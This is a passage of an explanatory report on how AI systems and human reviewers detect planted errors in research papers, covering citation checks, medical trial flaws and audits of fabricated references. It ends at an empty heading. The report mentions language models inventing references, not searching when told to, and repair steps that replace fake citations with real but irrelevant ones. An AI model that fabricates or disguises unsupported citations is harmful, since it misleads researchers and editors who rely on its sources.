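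Even in astrophysics, where it could read the sources, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors, usually because it never selected the faulty sentence for checking. Choosing what to check had replaced access to sources as the limit on citation checking. The numerical check also failed to select faulty passages, but Skepthical often caught those errors in its general reading of the paper.

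The ranking of two review tools also reversed between error types, which is hard to explain with a single underlying ability. In astrophysics, Claude Code with the long instructions scored 11 points higher than Skepthical on numbers, but 20 points lower on citations and 27 points lower on general issues. All three differences were significant. The reversal may have little to do with the underlying models, though, because the two systems require different checks and Skepthical uses models from more companies.

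### False flags about mathematics

AI systems detect mathematical and numerical errors at similar rates, but their false flags suggest that they are less advanced at checking mathematics. On the clean copies, the panel judged 30% of the leading systems' mathematical flags clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their flags for general issues. Half of all the false flags were mathematical.

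In astrophysics, 17% to 27% of the single models' flags were clearly false under the medium prompt, compared with 3% to 6% under the long instructions. Most of the extra false flags concerned mathematics, where the medium prompt also produced high detection rates. A standard that limits false flags would therefore place mathematics later in the order of skills acquired than one that counts only the errors found.

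The 67% may be too high. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge whether a mathematical flag was false, but in the astrophysics papers that module found only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical as a whole found. The models that read the whole paper found most of the others. A module that misses so many real errors may also reject valid flags. The human check covered only detection, so nobody compared the module's verdicts with a person's.

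The verdicts on general issues are uncertain too. The judges' votes correlated at about 0.9 when they decided whether a planted error had been found, but at between 0.3 and 0.6 when they decided whether a general flag was false, because they had no answer key for the flags.

### Whether the scores reveal an order

Zubeldia and colleagues graded severity only within each type, so the gaps between types might only reflect how hard the planted errors were. A simple test is to compare the hardest errors of one type with the easiest of another, using average rates for the systems that found more than a handful of errors.

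Citation errors still rank last under this test. In astrophysics, the systems found 24% of the blatant citation errors and 54% of the subtle numerical ones. In machine learning, they found 52% and 57%. In both fields, they also found a larger share of the subtle mathematical errors than of the blatant citation errors. So the last-place ranking doesn't depend on whether the severity grades are comparable across error types, at least for these systems and these kinds of misreporting.

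Shifting the error grades by a level or two could also change whether numbers or mathematics comes first. In astrophysics, the systems found 59% of the blatant mathematical errors and 54% of the subtle numerical errors. In machine learning, they found 64% and 57%. Given these results and the effect of the medium prompt, there is little basis for saying that AI systems learned to check one before the other.

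All the leading models in the test date from about the same period, so the scores show which skills were stronger in 2026, not which improved first. Gemini's results show why it is risky to treat weaker models as stand-ins for earlier ones. Its total in machine learning more than quadrupled when the instructions changed, so much of its weakness with the short request evidently came from how it interpreted the task, not from what it was able to do.

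The test also covers only parts of the skills. Its mathematical errors are altered equations, rather than flaws such as an unstated assumption in a proof. It includes no code and no missing control experiments. Zubeldia and colleagues also left out judgments of novelty and significance because these generally lack a clear right answer. The test measures skill at assessing methods only through scattered general issues, such as a conclusion that claims more than the experiment supports.

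Litvak's psychology papers contain more errors of that sort, drawn from 62 categories that include statistics, causal inference and whether a measure captures what it should. The best of the eleven systems tested, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so systems with similar scores often caught different errors. Refine.ink, a paid reviewing service, was among the best on study design, statistics and internal consistency but among the weakest on causal inference and on whether findings generalise. "Method" would be hard to put in one place in an order of acquisition, because the same system can be strong on some parts of it and weak on others.

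Litvak also found that systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments. With its extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on ten papers and found 66 errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and found 52. He didn't measure how many comments were wrong, so some systems may have caught more errors partly by flagging problems more readily.

Skill on one test may not carry over to another, even when both plant errors in papers from the same field. According to *Tampered ML* (2026), Tu and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, PaperAudit-Bench, tests structured error detection in long machine-learning papers, while *FLAWS* (2025) plants errors that invalidate a paper's claims. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the PaperAudit-Bench detector on their own faulty copies. It found 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 2.8% in machine-learning papers, and had one of the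 highest rates of false flags. The detector uses a model with only 14 billion parameters, so either its size or its training could explain the failure. Its scores are too close to zero to rank the four error types.

### Errors near and far from the main claim

The type of error may matter less than where it falls in the paper's argument. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw a graph of each of 257 papers from five AI conferences. The graph links evidence, methods, theorems and experimental details to the claims they support. A main claim has distance 0, a result that directly supports one has distance 1, and so on.

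For each paper, they picked one point at every distance and had a second model rewrite the paragraph containing it so that the paragraph contradicted the point. This gave 1,164 faulty copies, each with one contradiction. They tested several reviewing systems built on models from 2024 and 2025, including their own, which reads the paper in three passes before writing a review. The table shows the percentage of contradictions found at each distance.

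| Reviewer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass system, four reviews | 73 | 47 | 32 | 27 | 21 | 41 |
| Three-pass system, one review | 61 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 28 |
| Simple reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 23 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| Simple reviewer with GPT-4.1 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Teo and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the choice of model. But the GPT-4.1 version cut papers off at 6,500 tokens and the Claude version did not, so some of the gain may come from reading the rest of the paper.

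Every system found fewer errors as the distance from a main claim grew. The best system's detection rate fell from 73% at a main claim to 21% four links away. This decline only appears to support the locality argument, which concerns how much a reviewer must read to expose an error. The second model was told to put each contradiction within a single paragraph, so a reviewer should not have needed to connect distant passages to notice it.

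One possible reason is that the systems found minor contradictions but left them out of their reviews. The three-pass system is instructed to choose a few points from its notes in the last pass and build the review around them. A contradiction in a training setting might therefore appear in the notes but not in the review, which was all the judge received. This explanation fits the steady rise in detection as Teo and colleagues combined more reviews of the same paper, up to the six they tried. That rise would be unlikely if the system were unable to find the errors it missed.

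Another reason is that distance from a main claim is correlated with type of content. The rules for drawing the graph connect experimental details to evidence and evidence to claims, so a detail is normally at least two links from a main claim. The fall in detection may partly reflect a difference between checking claims and checking experimental settings. Teo and colleagues don't break the results down by type of content, so the effects of distance and content can't be separated.

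The judge, OpenAI's o3 model, almost never credited a system with finding an error that wasn't in the paper, but it recognised only 87% of the real finds in a sample of 50, which makes the scores slightly too low. The planted contradictions may also have been easier to notice than real mistakes, which would have raised the scores. People who read 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences.

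Teo and colleagues also tried the three-pass system on 211 papers that had been withdrawn because of an acknowledged error. It identified the same error as the withdrawal notice in 16% of them, or 26% when similar criticisms also counted. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, and many were longer than a conference paper, so the lower score can't be attributed to the use of real errors alone. Still, the system's 73% score on contradictions of a main claim is a poor guide to how often it would find an error that invalidates a paper.

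## Experiments that plant flaws in study design and reasoning

Experiments that plant flaws in method and reasoning have produced sharply different results. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint in which Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the flaws planted in reports of medical trials. A year earlier, the best model in *FLAWS*, GPT-5, found 39% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers, even with ten guesses per paper. Rust's team tested newer models, worked in a field with stricter conventions, and planted more familiar kinds of errors, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

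### What makes a flaw methodological

A paper can have a flawed method even when all its numbers are correct, so a reviewer has to ask what else could have produced the same result.

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatment by chance, so the groups should differ at the start only by luck. Suppose the drug does nothing, but doctors can see the next assignment and steer milder cases towards the drug. In both groups, 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover. If 70% of the treated group but only 30% of the comparison group are mild cases, 68% of the treated patients recover and 52% of the others, a 16-point difference caused entirely by the broken randomisation.

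A missing control has a similar effect. Suppose researchers give fifty people with back pain a new exercise programme, and their average pain falls from 7 to 4 on a ten-point scale. People tend to join such studies when their pain is at its worst, which means many of them would have improved without the exercises. The researchers can't tell how many without an untreated group for comparison.

The third example is a conclusion that the data do not support. A drug lowers cholesterol over twelve weeks, and the paper concludes that it prevents heart attacks, although the researchers never counted heart attacks. Medical researchers use "spin" to mean presenting results in ways that mislead readers about how well a treatment works. Spin is most common in the conclusions, according to *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026).

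### Human reviewers and three altered trials

Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested how well reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, find such flaws. They took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers took part, and between 418 and 522 of them read each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, reviewers found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), depending on the paper. Nearly a quarter found one or none, as *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance of published randomized clinical trials* notes.

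The number of errors noticed varied widely between reviewers. On the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, compared with the roughly 1.4 expected if every reviewer had the same independent chance of noticing each error. Some reviewers evidently looked much harder, or knew much more, than others.

A journal usually asks several people to review a paper, so peer review catches more errors than the average reviewer does alone. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors independently, they would find 61% between them. Real reviewers would probably find fewer because they tend to notice the same obvious faults.

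Other studies found similarly low detection rates among human reviewers. In an experiment with a fictitious manuscript, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* concludes that training and mentoring schemes have had little effect, and that many reviewers still don't understand trial reporting guidelines.

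### Fifteen models on the same manuscripts

Rust's team gave the 2008 manuscripts to 15 language models, none specially trained to review medical papers. Geekweek's *AI niezwykle skuteczna w wykrywaniu błędów w pracach naukowych*, a Polish news report, puts the detection rate at 27% for humans and 96% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% of the errors, GPT-6 Luna 86%, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, between 66% and 89%. The human figure is slightly below the 29% to 33% for major errors, perhaps because it also counts minor ones. The average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes across the models.

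The team also planted flaws in 58 trials published in 2026, and Opus 5.5 found 99% of them. Гоменюк (2026) writes in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, that these flaws were of the same 14 types as the old ones and that the weakest model scored 53%. The errors of 2008 also numbered 14, nine major and five minor.

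Neither Geekweek nor Гоменюк reports a detection rate for each type of flaw, but an average of 96% makes a very low rate for any one type unlikely. If the team planted all 14 types equally often, a model that missed one type completely could score at most 93%. On that assumption, Opus 5.5 found at least 44% of the flaws of every type in the old manuscripts and at least 86% in the new ones. But a weaker model that found 53% overall could have found every flaw of seven types and almost none of the rest, so the weaker models' results by type would be more useful for working out the order in which models learn to detect each type of flaw.

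### How fair the comparison with people is

The human reviewers had no instructions to list every error. A reviewer who noticed that the randomisation was broken had enough reason to reject the paper, and many may have stopped there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who worked on both *ReviewerGPT?* and *FLAWS*, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop after finding one serious flaw. The 27% therefore measures what reviewers chose to report, which may be much less than they could have found.

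The models could also use newer guidance on how to run a trial, including standards that, as Geekweek points out, were not yet in common use in 2008. A fairer test would ask present-day reviewers to find as many errors as they could in a fixed time. Still, the gap is large. If the instructions alone had halved the human score, the corrected score would be 54%, about level with the weakest of the 15 models and far below the best.

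Memorization is a more serious concern with the old manuscripts, because they are altered versions of published papers that may be in the models' training data. A model that remembered an original could notice what Schroter and colleagues had changed. The results on the 58 newer trials largely remove this concern, because most of those trials appeared after the models' training ended, the models had no internet access, and the best score was higher than on the old papers. But nobody has reported how well people do on the new set, so the 99% score can't be compared with human performance.

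The new set used new papers but the same 14 types of flaw, so it does not show whether models can find unfamiliar ones. Trial specialists have warned about faults such as biased allocation for decades, and a model may have learned from textbooks and earlier reviews to look for them in every trial. This skill is useful, and competent human reviewers use it too. But to find a flaw peculiar to one study, a reviewer has to work out how that experiment could produce a misleading result.

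Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews blind against a fixed answer key, so both judges came from the same company as the leading model, Opus 5.5. Favouritism is unlikely to explain much of the result, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored only two points less than Opus 5.5. The AI judges that Zubeldia and colleagues used also did not show favouritism, though they were slightly generous. Similar generosity here could change the ranking of the top two models, but it could not explain the gap of almost 70 points between Opus 5.5 and the human reviewers.

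### Complaints about unaltered trials

According to Geekweek, the models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases on control papers, where the team had planted no flaws. Because the judges worked from a fixed key, a "case" is probably one type of flaw in one paper. If so, a model would make two to four of the 14 possible complaints about an average unaltered trial. If a case is instead a whole paper, the models made no complaints about most unaltered trials and were much less of a nuisance.

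On the first reading, some of the measured detection could come from complaints that a model makes about almost any trial. Suppose a model really notices a share *s* of the planted flaws and would make the right complaint about a share *g* of the others anyway. Then

measured detection rate = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*.

If *g* is between 14% and 29%, *s* is 94% to 95% for a measured rate of 96%, and 34% to 45% for a measured rate of 53%. Habitual complaints therefore can't explain Opus 5.5's score, but they could account for a good part of the weakest model's.

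False positives would also lower precision in ordinary use. Suppose one trial in ten has a particular flaw, and a model finds it 96% of the time. About 43% of the model's flags would be correct with a false-positive rate of 14%, and about 27% with a rate of 29%. Even at the lower rate, the flaw would have to be present in more than half of all trials for only one flag in ten to be false. A model with these rates would meet the human standard for finding the 14 types of flaw, but it would fail a fixed standard that allowed only one flag in ten to be false.

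These calculations treat every complaint about an unaltered paper as false, which is too harsh. The most common complaint, including about trials in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, was that a paper's results did not sufficiently support its conclusions. Leading journals do publish overstated conclusions, and the fictitious manuscript showed that human reviewers easily miss them. How much support a conclusion needs is also partly a matter of judgment, and the answer key covers only the planted flaws. To check whether the complaints are valid, experts would have to read them without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Even then, as Гоменюк cautions, an error in an article does not mean that the study behind it is fundamentally wrong.

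Rust has said he no longer intends to review papers without AI, and that people should focus on a paper's novelty and wider context. This division of labour assumes that someone sorts the models' good criticisms from their bad ones, which requires knowledge of research methods.

### Errors that break a paper's main claim

Shah and three colleagues built *FLAWS* from papers that ICML accepted in 2025. Language models rewrote passages so that one of each paper's central claims no longer held, and a filter removed trivial or superficial edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted errors in 448 papers and GPT-5 in 265, with some papers in both sets. The researchers did not limit the errors to a list of types, and they designed the process to work on both theoretical and experimental papers, so the scores reflect more than skill at judging methods.

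The tested models had to return passages ranked by how likely each was to contain a major error. The table gives the percentage of altered papers in which one of the first three, or the first ten, passages contained the planted error.

| Model | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3 | 35.2 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
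| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7 | 19.8 |

The models performed similarly with three guesses. GPT-5 and DeepSeek did better than the others only with ten, and in about half of the papers where GPT-5 found the error, the right passage was not among its first three guesses. GPT-5 was evidently better at flagging the right passage than at ranking it above its other guesses. If it always used all ten guesses, a person checking them would read about 26 passages for every planted error found, although some of the other passages might contain genuine mistakes.

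These results are for 2025 models and probably understate what late-2026 models can do. The scoring was also strict, since a model had to point to the altered passage. A reviewer who writes that the experiments don't support the main claim may have understood the problem without doing that. Rust's judges compared whole reviews with an answer key, which is likely more forgiving.

*FLAWS* asked for errors directly, which probably raised the scores. Liu and Shah found that GPT-4 did better when asked to look for errors than when asked to review the paper. People may have a similar weakness, since evaluating several criteria at once can make them worse at each one.

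Dycke and Gurevych (2025) kept the broader request, asking AI systems to write ordinary reviews of papers with and without inserted errors of logic. They then used a smaller language model to measure whether the reviews of the faulty versions focused more on soundness. Only the faulty reasoning differs between the versions, so any consistent difference between the reviews must come from it. But this measures detection only indirectly. An AI system could dwell on soundness for the wrong reason, or identify the faulty inference in one sentence and devote no more space to soundness overall. The result therefore can't be compared with the detection rates of 39% and 96%.

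Models score low on naturally occurring errors as well as on the planted ones in *FLAWS*. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reports that every model scored below 22% on SPOT, a set of 91 errors from published papers.

### Checking trials against a written standard

Medicine has a written standard for part of a reviewer's work. The Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) list what the report of a randomised trial should contain, for example how the researchers generated the random sequence and hid upcoming assignments from the staff who enrolled patients. The list first appeared in 1996 and was last revised in 2025. It makes omissions easier to find because a reviewer can look for each item in turn and doesn't have to think of what might be missing.

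Models from 2025 did badly at identifying where published trials failed to comply with the CONSORT reporting guideline. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, tested 16 models on 150 trials whose omissions were natural rather than planted. Two methodologists labelled each of 37 items in every trial as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. GPT-5 mini had the best F1 score for finding non-compliant items, 0.385 out of 1, compared with its 0.881 for compliant items.

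A crude rule would have achieved an F1 score higher than 0.385. Of the 150 trials, 131 failed to report properly how the researchers carried out the randomisation, 93 how they concealed the assignments, and 84 when they recruited patients. Flagging these three items in every trial, without reading any of the papers, would produce 450 flags, 308 of them correct, and an F1 score of about 0.47 over all 847 non-compliant items. The rule was chosen with hindsight, but its score suggests that the models gained little from reading the papers.

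He and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models overall, had an average F1 score of 0.634 over the three labels. Based on their separate scores, that average can't be higher than 0.617, because Gemini scored 0.887 on compliant items and no model exceeded 0.385 on non-compliant items or 0.579 on items that did not apply. The discrepancy is small and doesn't change the main weakness.

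The models' explanations show two common mistakes. When a report had no statement about changes to the trial's methods, the models often labelled the item "not applicable", although CONSORT counts the missing statement as a failure. They also cited descriptions of how researchers generated the random sequence as evidence that the researchers had concealed it. These are separate safeguards, because a doctor who can read a randomly generated list can still choose which patient to enrol next.

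Training on the standard may help. ICT&health's *AI verbetert nauwkeurigheid en transparantie medisch onderzoek* describes a model that researchers at the University of Illinois trained on 200 trial reports to check 83 items from CONSORT and a related guideline. The model reached an F1 score of 0.742 on single sentences and 0.865 on whole articles. However, ICT&health gives no separate score for missing items, and the models He and colleagues tested also scored well when the information was present.

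Judging a trial requires some interpretation, even with a checklist. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even experts are inconsistent when they assess a trial's "risk of bias", meaning how likely its design is to have distorted the result. Lettner and colleagues compared AI with people at this task. In a passage that appears in HIFA's *Peer reviewers using AI to conduct instant 'peer review'* (2026), they concluded that AI is reliable on the objective parts but limited on judgments that depend on context. If that holds for newer models, AI systems learn to check a trial's stated procedures before they learn to judge how much a departure from them matters.

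### Where the gap comes from

Newer models are very likely part of the explanation. Shah and his colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7 for *FLAWS*, but it often failed to detect any errors. They replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found 21.5% of the errors within ten guesses. Both models come from the same company and did the same kind of task, so this is better evidence of progress than a comparison across experiments. GPT-5.5's high score on Litvak's psychology papers is further evidence, because it shows that by 2026 a good model could find many methodological flaws outside medicine and outside a set of 14 types.

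But progress is probably not the whole explanation. The weakest of the 15 models that Rust's team tested found 53% of the planted flaws, more than GPT-5 found in *FLAWS*. Either the altered trials were an easier test or the scoring was more lenient, unless even that model was better than GPT-5 at finding such errors.

Medical checklists could make the test easier. Geekweek makes a similar point about clinical trials, whose rigid procedures make departures from the norm easier to spot. But checklists are not enough on their own, because the models that He and colleagues tested did poorly on a task defined by one. A stronger model may be able to use the same guidance properly, for instance by counting an item as failed when the paper does not mention it. People may have scored so low because many reviewers did not know the guidelines or did not go through them item by item.

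The checkability argument predicts that AI systems will learn to check methods late, because no program can decide whether an experiment tests its hypothesis. But medical researchers have spent decades turning some of that judgment into lists of specific questions with fairly clear answers. AI systems may therefore learn to check the method of a drug trial well before that of a study in a young field without such a list, even though both tasks count as the same review skill.

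How the errors were made also affects which skill they test. Schroter and colleagues chose faults that a trained reviewer of trials should recognise. The errors in *FLAWS* depended on each paper's own claims, and the filter removed the superficial ones. To find the remaining errors, a model has to understand what the paper is trying to show, and knowing the field's common faults helps less. These errors are closer to a flaw peculiar to one study, but because language models made them, they may differ from the mistakes researchers make.

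Testing GPT-5 on the altered trials, or Opus 5.5 on the papers in *FLAWS*, would separate the effect of newer models from that of easier errors. To isolate the effect of checklists, researchers could plant flaws in trials that satisfy every reporting rule. For example, they could alter a trial so that it compares a new drug with too low a dose of an established one, and report that dose accurately. The checklist would not reveal the flaw, so the reviewer would need to know enough about the older drug to see that the comparison was unfair.

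## Tests of checking citations and numbers

Checking a citation can mean confirming that the cited work exists, that the reference gives its title, authors, year and other details correctly, or that the work supports the sentence citing it. Much of this is lookup, but the tasks get harder in that order, and only the last requires reading the cited work. In checking numbers, recomputing an average takes only arithmetic, but the reviewer first has to know which numbers ought to agree, which is harder.

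### Whether the cited work exists

A program can search for a cited title in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and accept any record whose title is similar enough. If it finds no match, the work may be invented, it may be a government report that the databases don't cover, or the program may have misread the title.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University began studying invented references after a chatbot slipped one into a commentary he was polishing. He had checked every citation himself, he told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese interview, and it was the journal's editor who questioned the false one. His team then audited 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in *The Lancet*. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million carried an identifier that a program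 could look up. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. The program retrieved the record belonging to each identifier and scored how closely it matched the details in the citing paper.
2. A series of filters removed harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles. A language model did some of this screening.
3. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
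4. If no database had the work, the program classed the reference as fabricated. If the work existed under another identifier, it recorded a reference error.

Investigators judged 4,046 references in 2,810 biomedical papers to be fabricated, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). About one paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The investigators could not determine the cause. The article lists careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) as possibilities.

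The system's precision was 91%, so roughly 364 of its 4,046 flags may be false, or about one per 267,000 references checked. The rate of false flags has to be extremely low because only about one reference in 24,000 is fabricated. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine references would have produced about 970,000 false flags. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, accepted that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but said that considerable details of the method were missing.

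Nobody knows the audit's detection rate. The audit skipped the 28.5 million references without a usable identifier, and an invented paper is less likely than a real one to have an identifier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this gap by searching for titles alone, in 111 million references from four collections of papers. The first search matched 95.1% of them. A language model then corrected badly extracted titles and discarded entries that were not academic references, which left 1.54% unmatched before a final search of Google Scholar. Some references went unmatched even before chatbots existed, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier level. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

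The two methods give very different rates for the same biomedical collection. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, or about 0.013% of the references it could check. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for August 2025, about twenty times as high. Topaz's method probably misses many fabricated references that lack identifiers, but the higher estimate may include real works that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues' method also estimates only how many references are false, so an editor can't use it to identify them.

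In October 2026, Topaz's team published a similar audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It classed 1,135 of 21.6 million references as fabricated, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Two experts examined a random sample of 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. The share of papers with fabricated references ranged from 4.3 per 10,000 in chemistry to 25.6 per 10,000 in physics. More than a third of all the fabricated references were in 27 papers.

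Human safeguards catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references survived. The Columbia team found fabricated references about twice as often in medical preprints as in peer-reviewed articles, but that comparison involves different papers, and the difference may arise because careful authors get published more often. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of computational linguistics conferences, notes that spotting invented references by hand is nearly infeasible outside one's own field. A program with database access therefore easily meets the human standard for this task.

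### Whether the details are right

A reference can point to a real paper and still give the wrong authors or year. The Columbia team, cited by CIDRAP, says about one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, so faulty details are far more common than invented works. Faulty details are also harder to judge, because a preprint and its journal version can have different years, and databases abbreviate names and venues differently.

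Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems ranging from wrong authors to works that could not be found. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references, 20, but missed 15 faulty ones. Of HalRef's flags, 31% were correct, slightly worse than if it had flagged every reference. The tools had trouble with extracting references from PDFs and with gaps in the databases. Topaz's team had mostly avoided the extraction problem by using references that publishers had already divided into fields.

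*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a larger test and a checking system of the same name. The system extracts a reference's details from the PDF, searches the web, and compares each field with what it finds. If the comparison fails, it checks Google Scholar and publishers' records. It labels a reference fake if the work doesn't exist or if any main detail is wrong beyond a set tolerance.

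The test has two parts. For one, the researchers altered real references, for instance by swapping a word in the title or adding an invented author. For the other, they collected 467 faulty references and 2,889 sound ones from actual manuscripts. The table gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate, both as percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Checker | Altered references | Collected references |
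|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91 / 0 | 78 / 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 / 94 | 75 / 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 / 14 | 75 / 14 |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 72 / 17 | 72 / 47 |
| CiteAudit | 97 / 4 | 95 / 5 |

Shi and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly consistent, which is true for Gemini and their own system but not for GPT-5.2 or Claude. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the sound references in one part and almost half in the other, while Claude's false-positive rate fell from 94% to 26%. A test made of altered references would have been a poor guide to how either model behaves on real bibliographies.

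Part of the reason may be that the models did not always look anything up. Shi and colleagues found that commercial chatbots did not reliably search even when told to. A model that doesn't search has to rely on memory, which is a bad source for references. Business News This Week reports on a preprint, also by the Columbia team, in which 26 language models invented 55% of the medical references they were asked for.

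Newer models do better on altered references. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) changed single details in real references and tested several checkers on them, including their own system, CiteTracer. Working from clean bibliography files, GPT-5.5 flagged 97% of the faulty entries, Claude Opus 4.7 87% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%. The three models ranked in the same order on every type of error in the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues when given the short request. CiteTracer flagged 99.8%. Hallucinator, which judges entries by title and author, flagged only 24.5%, because most of the entries had errors in other details.

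Li and colleagues also included 271 entries that a checker should label uncertain, though most checkers on the market offer only "real" or "fake". Some entries used a nickname for an author. In others, the researchers had invented a minor detail, such as a page range, that no database could confirm or refute. GPT-5.5 labelled only 3.9% of the invented details uncertain and usually called the reference wrong. The details were false, but GPT-5.5 had no evidence of that, so in a real bibliography it could also reject an accurate page range.

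CiteTracer flagged 929 of 957 references that conference organisers had judged fabricated, and marked the other 28 uncertain. That set contained no genuine references, so it could not measure false alarms. In the altered set, CiteTracer wrongly called 3.3% of sound entries fabricated when it worked from clean files and 6.8% when it worked from PDFs. At the higher rate, it would wrongly flag three or four references in a paper with 50 sound ones. If one reference in a hundred were wrong, fewer than a quarter of the system's flags would be correct even at the 3.3% rate.

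These false flags matter more now that researchers can be penalized for fabricated references. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references in its 2026 cycle, and the preprint server arXiv threatens a one-year ban, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. People therefore still have to check the flags, which can take a lot of work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 were invented, though its manual check was deliberately conservative.

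### Whether the source supports the claim

To check whether a cited work supports a sentence, a system obtains the work's full text, divides it into passages and retrieves those that seem most relevant to the sentence. A language model then compares these passages with the claim. *SemanticCite* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which chooses between "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain" and shows the text behind its verdict.

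A checker can compare a claim with the right paper and still misjudge it. In the invented paper on text classifiers, the team cites a study for the claim that wrong labels harm small models most, but the study never tested a large model. A search of the study would turn up several passages about wrong labels and small models, which might all sound supportive, and there may be no sentence saying that large models weren't tested. The checker has to notice what the experiments left out, which is close to finding a flaw in method.

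Most tests cover only part of this procedure. According to *RefVerifier*'s (2026) dataset survey, SciFact and SCitance compare claims with abstracts only. SciCiteVal uses distortions that researchers planted, and SemanticCite starts from a preselected citing sentence. Citation-Integrity, a biomedical set, does mark the relevant evidence in full papers. A high score on a supplied sentence would be weak evidence of performance on a whole manuscript, because a system also has to select the faulty sentence, which Skepthical often failed to do.

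How much a model can read also affects its own citations. *MagTrace* (2026) tested systems that trace what researchers have reported about the magnetic order of materials (how the atoms' magnetic moments line up). Without a search tool, the model's citations often did not lead to a real paper. Of its 122 citations to real papers with a readable abstract, 21 (17%) had an abstract that contradicted the claim they were cited for. With a single search, this happened in 65 of 1,274 cases (5%), and with a full research agent in 36 of 550 (7%). A database lookup would not have caught these errors, because the cited papers all exist. A model judged the citations from abstracts alone, so it may have missed support or contradiction elsewhere in the papers.

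Systems that repair references can make this worse. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi et al.), by a different team from CiteAudit's, tested six AI research systems on clinical data. Adding a step that verified and replaced references raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9 out of 100. A reviewer of the preprint objected that the step confirmed only that the replacements existed, and that nobody had checked whether they supported the text. An editor can take an invented reference as a warning, but replacing it with a real, irrelevant one removes that warning and leaves the claim unsupported.

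Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made a similar criticism of the *Lancet* audit. He told Retraction Watch that real references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are the larger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them. Skepthical found about half of the planted misreports, which suggests he was a little too pessimistic, but nobody has run a support check on a scale close to that of the Columbia audits.

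### Recomputing p-values and averages

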